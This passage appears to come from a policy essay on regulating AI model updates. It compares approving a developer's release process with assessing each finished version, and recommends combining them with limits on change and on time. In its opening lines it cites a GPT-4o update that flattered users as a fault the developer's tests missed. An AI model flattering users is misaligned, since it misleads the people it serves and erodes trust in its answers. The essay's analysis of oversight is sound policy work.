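But a developer can follow a process that looks sound and still release a bad model. OpenAI's process for releasing the flattering GPT‑4o update had no test for flattery. A regulator reviewing that process beforehand would have had to notice the missing test to catch the problem. Assessing the finished version gives outsiders another chance to find a fault that the developer didn't plan for.

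Approving each version has its own weakness, because small losses can still add up unless assessors also use a fixed baseline.

The strongest arrangement would therefore combine the two. The regulator would approve a process for routine updates, with a limit on the total change from the assessed version, and require a full outside assessment whenever the model reached that limit or a set time had passed. A time limit alone would allow many updates between assessments if the model were updated often. At one update every five hours, there would be about 146 between monthly assessments and about 876 between six-monthly ones. A limit on measured change could trigger the assessment sooner, but it would cover only the behaviours someone had chosen to measure.
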